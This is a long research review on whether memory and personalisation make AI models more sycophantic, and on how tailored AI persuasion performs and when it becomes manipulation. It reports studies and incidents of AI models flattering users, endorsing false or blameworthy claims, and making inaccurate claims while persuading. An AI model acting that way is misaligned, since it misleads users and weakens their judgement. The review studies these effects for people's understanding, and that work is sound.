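Jain and colleagues had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks, and each student sent about 90 queries. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten conflicts, with or without a student's history in the prompt. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong, and in all ten they had voted against the person asking. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

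Some prompts contained the raw chats, and others contained a memory profile that a model had distilled from them. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with raw chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
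| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini approved of the user in roughly three-quarters of these cases, up from fewer than a third without one. The exact size of the increase is less certain. Strictly, the 45 points describe only students who were neither men nor liberals, because the statistical model had separate terms for those two groups. The researchers found no significant differences between the groups, but 38 people are too few to rule them out.

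The short profile probably had more effect than the chats it summarised because it came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information in the profile. Two other results support this. Made-up chats that contained nothing about the student still raised sycophancy by 9 points in Gemini and 15 in Llama. In the two models the researchers checked, replies were no more flattering when the model inferred the student's personality more accurately. The models may have become more agreeable because they were acting as someone's personal assistant, without inferring what that person wanted to hear.

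Perspective sycophancy did depend on how accurately the model inferred the user's views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained government policies on subjects such as immigration and healthcare, with and without access to a student's chats. The students rated how close each explanation came to their own politics on a four-point scale. Adding the chats made no clear difference on average, but explanations were rated about a quarter to half a point closer when the model had inferred the student's views very accurately than when it had inferred nothing.

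That is a modest shift, and some students might welcome it. A conservative who asks for one possible healthcare policy may well want one that conservatives support. But she didn't ask for a conservative policy, and may mistake the answer for a neutral account.

The study could not test the memory features of commercial assistants because companies don't give researchers the access this would require. It used a fairly simple method to build its profiles, so the results may be better or worse in the products people use.

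### Meta's stricter test

The Meta team built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with a claim made by a particular invented user. The researchers labelled the claims in advance, for example as false, contested or impossible to verify. An AI grader then placed each reply in one of seven classes, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. A reply counted against the model only if the claim warranted a challenge and the model did not give one. The grader agreed with human judges on 92% of 299 test replies.

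Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave these messages to 14 models. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile had little effect.

So in this test the content of the profile did matter. That may be partly because the researchers wrote each message for one invented user. If a proud beekeeper claims that honey cures allergies, a profile that describes his hives is more likely to make the model go along with him than a profile of an accountant.

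Personal conversation also had some effect of its own. A long chat history raised inappropriate agreement by about two points even when it belonged to a different user, whereas an equally long exchange about maths, science and coding lowered it by 1.45 points. When the researchers put that technical exchange between the profile and the message, the profile had much less effect, and the total increase was only 2.42 points.

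This measure is stricter than the one in the student study because it checks whether each claim deserved agreement. Jain and colleagues relied on Reddit's verdicts, but they had ChatGPT rewrite the posts in more general terms so that any student could plausibly have asked the question. The rewriting may have removed some of the details that turned readers against the writer, so a reply that found no fault with the shorter version might be defensible. But their rule was lenient towards the models, since a reply with any hint of blame did not count as flattery.

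The 45-point and 6.97-point increases therefore can't be compared. The first is for a single model answering ten questions with real students' profiles and an instruction to personalise, while the second is an average over 14 models, thousands of questions and invented users. Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested in both studies. Its increase in Meta's was at most 21.4 points, the largest for any model there, which is less than half its increase in the student study. Neither number measures how often assistants flatter people in everyday use, and the Meta team describes its experiment as a stress test.

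### When a memory takes over the answer

Memories can also distort answers to factual questions. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from space. The question is neutral, but the assistant has stored a memory that the user once mentioned being taught at school that the wall is visible even to the naked eye. That memory can lead the assistant to repeat the mistake.

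The researchers asked three models factual questions with and without a mistaken memory of this kind. All three were less accurate with the memory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the worst affected. Its rate of sycophantic answers rose from 24.3% to 52.3%, and its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%.

A user who states a false belief in her question may notice when the model repeats it. If the model draws that belief from an earlier chat, she may take the answer as independent confirmation. The stored belief can also affect many later answers. Even accurate memories can mislead. Xiang and colleagues point out that when a user asks which laptop has the stronger specifications, the model shouldn't pick her favourite over a better one.

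*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) treats sycophancy as one of three forms of "over-personalisation". Another is irrelevance, where the assistant brings up personal details that have nothing to do with the question. For example, a keen cook who asks about the difference between two internet protocols probably doesn't want it explained with a cooking analogy. The third is repetition, where the assistant keeps returning to the same few facts.

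The test has 1,700 questions based on the long conversation histories of 20 users. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%, depending on the model and the memory system. Those figures overstate the harm, because a model without memory can hardly bring up irrelevant memories, so it starts with a nearly perfect score on that part. They also combine all three faults.

The test's sycophancy questions measured how well models resisted false statements that users made or implied. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. More elaborate memory systems generally did worse on the whole test, but on the sycophancy questions, simple retrieval of old conversations lowered scores about as much.

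Hu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' attention, the weight a language model gives to different parts of a prompt. After adjusting for length, they found that the retrieved memories received more than twice as much attention as the user's question. The memory systems also retrieved something even when nothing relevant was stored. Attention is only a rough guide to what determines an answer, but a system that always retrieves something and gives it heavy weight is likely to use memories that aren't relevant.

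In *PersistBench* (2026), turning memory off cut sycophancy substantially in all five models tested, but they still failed about 30% of the time. Some of those failures may come from the scoring, because the AI judge still had access to the stored beliefs and may have marked a model down for matching a belief that the model had never been given.

### Flattery for everyone

If models flatter people they know nothing about, their training probably encourages it. A common explanation is that people prefer flattering answers and companies train models on those preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this in three large collections of human ratings. The preferred answer was the more agreeable one somewhat more often than the rejected answer was, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. In most comparisons, the two answers differed little or not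 at all in agreeableness, and people often favoured agreement most strongly where the user was right.

There were exceptions. When users made unjustified claims about morality or their relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, but slightly negative in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries. So the explanation holds for some kinds of question and some groups of raters. The team didn't train any models on these ratings, and even a small preference for agreement could grow during training, because training repeatedly pushes a model towards whatever scores well.

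Companies also use AI judges to grade answers during training. The Meta team asked a model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rules rewarded it. The rule for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers trained a small Llama model under rules that either emphasised or suppressed each of 20 values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% with the emphasising rules and 36.93% with the suppressing ones, a gap of 2.95 points. Agreement was higher with the emphasising rules for all 20 values, and supportiveness produced the largest gap, at about six points. But the team had picked those values because they seemed likely to encourage flattery, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that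 kind-sounding rules can teach a model to flatter, but not how much they have done so in commercial products.

A friendly manner can cause a similar problem. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to give warmer replies in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). The models' error rate on questions with checkable answers rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user also stated a false belief. Three of the models were separately trained to sound cold, and these versions stayed about as accurate as the originals or improved.

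This training was the same for every user, so it wasn't personalisation, but it matters for systems that respond to mood. When a user mentioned feeling sad, the gap in errors between the warm models and the originals grew to 11.9 points. An assistant that became warmer whenever it detected sadness might therefore be least reliable when users were feeling low, though the researchers didn't test such an assistant.

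### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a flattering AI is an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT was then using, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version praised people excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

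The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

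A few expert testers had told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the results of its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI's release process did not then include a test for sycophancy. The company sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Personalisation seems to have played a small part at most. The changes included better use of memory, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse "in some cases", but it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI published this assessment only a week after the release, and it had a commercial interest in its memory feature. Still, the ratings are the more convincing cause, because they came from users in general and changed the model for everyone, including people about whom ChatGPT had stored nothing.

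### What flattery does to people

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had behaved badly, according to other readers. On average, the models approved of the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases. One person asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable", as The Decoder reported.

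The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read an approving or disapproving reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either approved or disapproved. Approval made people 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship in the experiments with imagined disputes, and 10% less willing in the one with real conflicts. It also made them more certain that they had been right. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received disapproval.

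These experiments had no neutral condition, so the disapproving replies may have prompted apologies as much as the flattering ones prevented them. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. Under either explanation, someone who was in the wrong would have been more likely to apologise after a disapproving reply than a flattering one, so the difference may not matter much for her.

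People rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed their own view. Participants who believed an AI had written a reply thought less of it than those who believed a person had, but it influenced them just as much.

In the three-week American trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to a flattering AI were less satisfied with their real social contacts than people who talked to a neutral one, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The difference is small, and the researchers had listed this measure in advance as exploratory. Because the result compares two groups, it doesn't by itself show that anyone's satisfaction fell.

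Their explanation is that the flattering AI raised the standard that other people had to meet. Users of the neutral AI rated people 0.56 points higher than the AI at understanding them, but with the flattering AI the gap was only 0.13 points. In a separate experiment, a single flattering conversation led people to expect that a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them. That is plausible, since a relative who doesn't know the whole story has to ask questions, and may take the other side.

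When 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. They tended to choose it because it seemed to understand them, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

None of these assistants had a memory of its users, so the experiments show what flattery can do but not whether personalising it strengthens the effect. A reply that mentions Ann's night shifts might be more convincing than a general compliment. It might also make her wary, much as people in Google DeepMind's five-day experiment were at first less willing to act on advice from the personalised chatbots.

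### Must personalisation flatter?

The best evidence that personalisation need not make AI systems flatter their users is *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026). Kelley and Riedl gave nine models a description of an invented user, including age, job and personality, with no instruction on how to use it. Compared with replies written without the description, the personalised replies offered more emotional validation and were more hesitant, but on general requests for advice they also challenged the user's view of the problem more often. The models used the person's traits to suggest a different diagnosis, as a friend might point out that someone who hates conflict has probably not told her boss that she is unhappy.

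On Reddit conflicts where the user was at fault, the descriptions didn't change how much responsibility the models assigned. The student study found large increases using the same forum. The instruction to personalise may explain the difference. The kind of profile may also explain it, since a list of traits gives a model less to flatter than a summary of someone's hopes and troubles. The two studies also tested different models.

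Personalisation had a worse effect in debates. The models became more open to the user's position, and over ten rounds of objections, one model changed its position significantly more often when the objections drew on personal experience. On factual questions, Kelley and Riedl found no systematic increase in agreement with wrong answers. However, their user descriptions contained no mistaken beliefs, whereas MemSyco-Bench did supply such beliefs.

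Personalisation doesn't have to make a model flatter its users. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change when given a real student's profile, and Claude 4.6 Opus changed very little in Meta's test. A company can give a model facts about a user without also pushing it to please her, and can leave those facts out when she asks a factual question, such as whether the Great Wall is visible from space.

Flattery is harder to avoid when a system learns from each person's ratings. In the reward model described earlier, agreement could be another feature of a reply, with a separate weight for each user. If Ann gives higher ratings to replies that agree with her, that weight rises and she gets more of them. Ben, who likes an argument, would get fewer. For him, a personal model would be better than one trained on everybody's ratings, which would flatter him because most people seem to like flattery. Many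 users may be like Ben, since about 45% of the people who tried all three AIs in the American experiment preferred the neutral or the challenging one.

Ann would be worse off, and she may be the one who most needs to hear another view. Even without a user profile, the models in Meta's test agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% of messages whose writers seemed open to it.

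## Does tailoring a message to a person's profile or mood make it more persuasive?

On average, tailoring a message to someone's profile makes it only slightly more persuasive than a good message written for everybody, and in some experiments it made the message less persuasive. In the largest study so far, giving AI models personal data about the people they were talking to increased the shift in opinion by less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Very few researchers have tested tailoring to mood, and the most striking result comes from a study of only 24 people.

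### The same persuader, with and without the data

Microtargeting means fitting a persuasive message to an individual's traits, views or circumstances. Suppose a children's hospital uses AI to write Ann a fundraising appeal, which opens with a story about a toddler because she has a small child. If she gives £10, that doesn't show that the tailoring worked, because she might have given the same amount after reading a plain appeal.

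To find out, researchers need one persuader and two randomly chosen groups. The same AI writes to both groups with the same instructions, but its prompt includes facts about the reader for only one of them. The effect of tailoring is then:

average result with the data − average result without the data

This can be negative. Ann may find the toddler story mawkish and give nothing.

Many well-known results come from other comparisons. Some studies compare an AI that has personal data with a human who has none, so the difference could come from the AI or from the data. Others compare a message that matches the reader with one that matches somebody else. If a hospital's matched appeals raise £5 per person, its generic ones £5 and its mismatched ones £3, the matched appeals raise £2 more than the mismatched ones but no more than the generic ones.

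*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes how much an untailored comparison group can matter. In three political experiments by Lin and colleagues, a chatbot tailored its answers to every participant's stated preferences, and a later analysis identified personalisation as its most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, some participants got a chatbot that did not tailor its answers, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups.

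*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the results of seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared AI with human persuaders. The overall difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing, though results varied widely between studies. This suggests that AI persuades about as well as people do, but it can't show whether tailoring helps, because only one of the seven studies gave the AI any personal data.

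### Advertisements matched to personality

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence for tailoring. It reports seven experiments with 1,788 people, in which AI wrote messages from short prompts, such as a request for an iPhone advertisement "for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Extraverts tended to prefer that advertisement, and people who valued loyalty tended to prefer a climate speech about loyalty. Of 33 tests, 20 gave statistically significant evidence that matching worked. Matching to agreeableness had no clear effect in any experiment. Telling people that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities didn't noticeably weaken the effect.

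Most of those experiments had no generic message, but the last one did. Matz and colleagues invited back 297 people whose personalities they had measured at least six months earlier. ChatGPT wrote each person an advertisement for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike trainers, both based on that person's most extreme trait. They also saw generic advertisements for the same products.

Based on the first advertisement each person saw, people said they would spend $117 more on the trip when the advertisement was tailored, on a scale that went up to $2,000. Comparing each person's answers to both versions gave a gain of $58. For the trainers, the gains were about $5 and $2, too small to distinguish from chance.

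Nobody had to pay for the trip, and people spend hypothetical money more freely than their own. Also, in the examples that Matz and colleagues print, all three tailored advertisements for Rome are longer than the generic one and describe more things to do there, so a longer generic advertisement might have closed some of the gap.

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, found that tailoring an advertisement to a reader's personality helped for one of the two traits they tested. They showed 400 Americans one-line advertisements for an invented phone. People high in openness rated the AI's advertisement for open people 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 among other readers. Neurotic readers rated the advertisement for neurotic people slightly lower than others did, though that difference could be chance.

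This is weak evidence for tailoring because it compares two kinds of reader rather than two kinds of message. Open people may just like new phones more than others do. The same paper reports that 59.1% of people preferred AI advertisements to human ones, but none of the advertisements in that experiment were tailored.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, dealt with this problem better. They asked 440 people, and then another 804, to rate how persuasive they found ten real political advertisements from Facebook. A language model had scored how well each text would appeal to people who are open to experience. Participants found an advertisement more persuasive when its score was close to their own openness, even after the researchers controlled for the person's openness and the advertisement's score. However, these ratings don't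 show whether the advertisements changed anyone's mind.

### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, measured changes of mind. They had 900 people debate questions such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

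The odds that someone ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal information about them than when it was a human without that information. Leaving out ties, the AI was the more persuasive of the two 64.4% of the time (1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644). This result combines the effect of the AI with the effect of the information, so it doesn't show how much tailoring alone contributed.

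Comparing GPT-4 with and without the six facts isolates their effect. Without them, its odds of persuading someone were 21.9% higher than the human's, a difference that could be chance. Dividing the odds ratio with the facts (1.812) by the ratio without them (1.219) gives 1.487, so the facts appear to have raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%. The original article called this increase statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The plausible range runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher.

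Most of that range is above zero, so the data may well have helped, but the experiment was too small to confirm this. Human opponents who received the same six facts did no better than those who didn't. GPT-4's advantage over humans when it had those facts was also less certain on topics where people tend to hold strong opinions.

### Political messages and longer conversations

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested all three kinds of message. GPT-4 wrote each participant a short political text on the spot. Some texts used correct facts about the reader, some used incorrect ones, and some simply made the best case GPT-4 could. The table shows how many percentage points each kind moved opinion compared with a control group.

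| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Generic | Tailored to incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the generic message was slightly more persuasive than the tailored one, but the difference could be due to chance. On China and NATO, tailoring clearly made the message less persuasive. Giving GPT-4 nine facts about the reader worked no better than giving it one.

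In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

A null result like these can hide a small benefit. To detect one, researchers need a number of people per group of roughly

n ≈ 16 × (s ÷ δ)²

where s is how widely opinions vary and δ is the difference they hope to find. If opinions vary by 20 points, a difference of half a point takes about 25,600 people per group. Researchers can manage with fewer if they adjust for people's starting opinions, but most studies of tailoring have had only a few hundred people in total.

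In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

The researchers tried three methods of personalisation. In one, the prompt included the person's starting opinion and written reasons for it. In another, they trained models on conversations paired with this information and facts such as age and political party. In the third, a reward model picked the most promising of a dozen or more possible replies, with or without access to the person's data.

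Overall, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any study. Telling the model to use facts and evidence helped about five times as much, raising the average effect from 8.34 points to 10.60. Appealing to the person's own moral values and drawing out their views before arguing also involve a kind of tailoring, but both did worse than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

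When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to persuade people with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A campaign that wants to mislead people may therefore find their personal data less useful than a model that can produce 25 factual-sounding claims in one conversation.

### Why the results differ

**The generic message may already be strong.** If the best argument for sanctions on China appeals to almost everyone, a model that replaces it with one aimed at young Democrats will probably be less persuasive. Tailoring can also make a message less persuasive when the arguments stay the same. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people whether an invented city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. An AI assistant then gave them a fixed set of counterarguments. For some people, it added analogies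 from their job, studies or hobbies, introduced with a phrase such as "Let me explain it based on your background".

The plain assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts most. Adding either the analogies or the praise and emojis made it less persuasive, but with both it was about as persuasive as the plain version. People may have found it clumsy when the assistant announced that it was using their background. A system that used their background without mentioning it might do better.

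**The data may be poor.** Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the Rome experiment, objected that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographic facts instead of richer psychological traits, and that GPT-4 had barely tailored its messages. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that the tailoring was slight, but answered that facts such as age and party shape political views and are the data campaigns have.

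Both sides have a point. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues weakens the objection, because using people's own explanations of why they opposed a policy added very little to persuasion, even though such explanations are much more useful to a persuader than age. The objection still stands in part because the study didn't test personality.

Real persuaders also have to guess, and wrong guesses are costly. Let g be the gain over a generic message when the profile is right, and l the loss when it is wrong. Tailoring pays on average only if the share of correct profiles is above

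l ÷ (g + l)

Tailoring gained 0.43 points in the 2025 study, while wrongly tailored messages scored 3.08 points below generic ones in 2024. At those rates, the profile has to be right 88% of the time for the gains to offset the losses. This is only an illustration, because the numbers come from different experiments, but GPT-4's guesses about personality from ordinary chats, described earlier, were nowhere near that reliable.

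*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) also reports that readers found AI-written appeals less persuasive than generic ones when the AI had tailored them to the wrong kind of person. For example, an older religious conservative might read an appeal written for a young left-wing atheist. In the paper's two experiments, 1,300 Americans read six short appeals for cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

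Correctly tailored appeals raised more money than generic ones only in the second of the two experiments. They received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Both experiments used the same AI-written appeals, so better AI writing can't explain why the results differed. The human-written appeals were new in the second experiment, and people had written the tailored ones for readers like themselves.

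**How much tailoring helps depends on the topic.** An advertisement for a weekend in Rome can promote nightlife, ruins or rest, depending on the reader, but there are fewer ways to vary one for trainers. In politics, tailoring may add less because many people have already heard the arguments that suit them.

**An AI without a profile can still tailor its replies to what someone types.** If a man says he opposes a new railway because it would cross his brother's farm, the model can talk about compensation for farmers. The supposedly untailored models in the 2025 study could all do this, so the 0.43 points measure what stored data added to ordinary conversation.

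This may also help explain why the six facts seemed to have a larger effect in the GPT-4 debates. Participants defended an assigned side, so GPT-4 could learn less about them from their arguments, and it could write only one or two sentences at each stage. But adaptive conversation can't be the whole explanation, because Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring single messages, which can't adapt to a reply.

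**Researchers measure persuasion in different ways.** People may rate a message highly without acting on it, and some act on messages they don't rate highly. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that adapting an AI's arguments to a person's context raised the rate at which people reconsidered a decision from 35.0% to 59.2%, with no detectable change in what they thought of the AI. A study that only asked for ratings would have missed this large effect.

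*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the kinds of conversation that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most action. A strategy based on information was among the best at changing minds and the worst at getting people to take actions such as signing a petition. The advantage of facts over personal data in the 2025 study might therefore shrink or disappear if researchers counted signatures or votes instead of measuring opinions.

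### Tailoring to a mood

A persuader who knows someone's mood could choose a better moment or a gentler tone, as most people do when they ask a favour. The best-known experiment on mood and online content instead tried to change how people felt.

For a week in January 2012, Facebook experimented on the news feeds of 689,003 users without telling them. It left out some positive posts for one group and some negative posts for another. Adam Kramer, a Facebook researcher, and two academic co-authors published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones in their own posts. The opposite happened when Facebook left out negative posts.

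The Facebook study became notorious because users had not given informed consent, and the journal later published a statement of concern. Whether or not the influence was wrongful, it was very weak, with the largest change being about one word in a thousand. The words people post also don't reliably show how they feel, since someone who sees friends complaining may hold back their own good news. Facebook didn't match posts to users' existing moods or try to persuade them, so the experiment provides little evidence about mood-based persuasion.

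Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested that more directly in Australia. Wearing a virtual-reality headset, 24 people each held four spoken conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot, which argued against opinions the participants had chosen. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

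While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the body data and 2.33 without, a difference of 1.42 points. Across all four conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. (The researchers left out three that began from a neutral opinion.)

The average extra movement was 0.57 points on the seven-point scale, or about 9.5 points on a 100-point scale. That is over twenty times what personal data added in the 2025 study. It would be surprising if pupil and pulse readings helped a chatbot persuade people so much more than knowing their politics and stated reasons did. The estimate is also very rough because it comes from only 24 people, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 points on the 100-point scale.

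A more serious problem is that the two versions of the chatbot differed in more than the data. Only the sensing version had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its reply. The other version asked more questions, with question marks in 92% of its replies compared with 68% for the sensing version. People may have been responding to the sensing version's more assertive style, which the instructions alone could have produced.

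In a small preliminary test, four judges looked for signs that the chatbot had adapted its replies to the person's emotions. They found them in 251 of 252 judgements when the chatbot had both the data and an instruction to use them, in 38 when it had only the instruction, and in 7 when it had only the data. This is some evidence that the data changed what the chatbot wrote, but the test didn't show that the chatbot had read anyone's feelings correctly or that the changes made it more persuasive. A better experiment would give every chatbot the same instructions, but give some the user's own signals and others a stranger's.

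After participants learned about the sensing, its advantage in the ratings fell to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers found no matching fall in how far opinions moved. People who know about the sensing might think less of the chatbot but still be influenced by it. The disclosure always came before the last two conversations, so tiredness might also explain the result.

### Small effects and repeated contact

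An average shift of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moved by less than half a point, or that one person in a hundred moved by 43 points and nobody else moved. The second would matter much more in an election. If tailoring changed one vote in every thousand among ten million voters, that would be 10,000 votes, enough to decide a close race. No experiment here has shown such an effect, and people who change their minds about one policy often still vote the same way.

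Cost is the other reason to take small effects seriously. When people had to write every version of an advertisement, a tiny gain rarely justified the work. Matz and colleagues point out that software could now infer a customer's traits, write the advertisement and revise it according to the customer's reactions, for almost nothing. At that cost, even a very small gain per person is worthwhile. But rival companies and political parties can do the same, and some of their efforts will cancel out. The danger may be greater when only one side has the data.

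The experiments may also overstate how persuasive AI is outside them, because they paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot. For the same reason, the experiments may miss one of the main uses of tailoring, which is to get someone to stop and read. Caffier and colleagues found that the AI's tailored posts won no more approval than its generic ones, but participants saw all six posts on one page and had to respond to each, so the study could not show whether tailoring stops people from scrolling past.

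Nearly all of these studies also lasted only one session. In Hackenburg and colleagues' one follow-up, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. That is impressive for one short conversation, but that figure covers the whole effect of talking to the AI, and the researchers don't report separately how long the benefit of personalisation lasted.

Advertisers rarely send just one message. A system like the NextAds proposal could show a customer a joke one day and a discount the next, then keep using whatever worked. Learning from her behaviour in this way may be far more useful than knowing her age or personality score. But she might also get used to the tactics, or start to find them creepy. An experiment that ends after one conversation can't show whether tailoring becomes more or less persuasive over time.

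## When does tailoring become manipulation or a loss of autonomy?

Tailoring becomes manipulation when it steers someone's choices by illegitimate means, but philosophers disagree about which means are illegitimate. An advertisement timed to reach people when they are lonely is manipulative on all three accounts below, but a well-paced thriller is manipulative on only some of them. A person may also lose control over her own tastes without anyone manipulating her, so loss of autonomy is a separate question.

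The small average effects in experiments on tailored persuasion don't settle whether tailoring is manipulative, because tricking somebody is objectionable even if the trick would have failed on most other people.

### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. "Covertly" means that the target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. By contrast, persuasion openly offers reasons and coercion openly removes options. On this account, a nutrition label is not manipulative, but putting salads at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, though the benefit may justify it.

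Tailored advertisements can seem manipulative even when nothing about them is hidden from the person they target. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, gives the example of Zaire, an expert in online advertising who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her plan not to have children.

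Susser and colleagues suspect that in cases of open temptation or guilt-tripping, the manipulator has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. That doesn't fit Zaire's case well, because the advertisers may not have cared whether she noticed. Klenk also objects that their account makes manipulation depend on the victim. By their account, if a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the salesman hasn't manipulated anyone, although he behaved exactly as he would have with a more gullible customer.

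The legal scholar Cass Sunstein looks at how the person decides. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), he calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He includes the vague word "sufficiently" deliberately, since without it the definition would cover a friend who recommends a restaurant in a cheerful voice. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) emphasises respect for that capacity. The first case it asks readers to judge is a platform whose AI learns what each user will click on and builds a feed to maximise engagement.

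Sunstein raises a problem for his own definition in a footnote to the earlier paper. Some judgements are properly automatic, such as an immediate liking for a food or a person. Suppose someone makes Ben hate mushrooms by showing him disgusting pictures whenever he eats them. This looks like manipulation, but it is hard to say that anyone bypassed Ben's deliberation, because he never needed to deliberate about mushrooms. The problem matters for entertainment because much of what people like in films and music is just as automatic.

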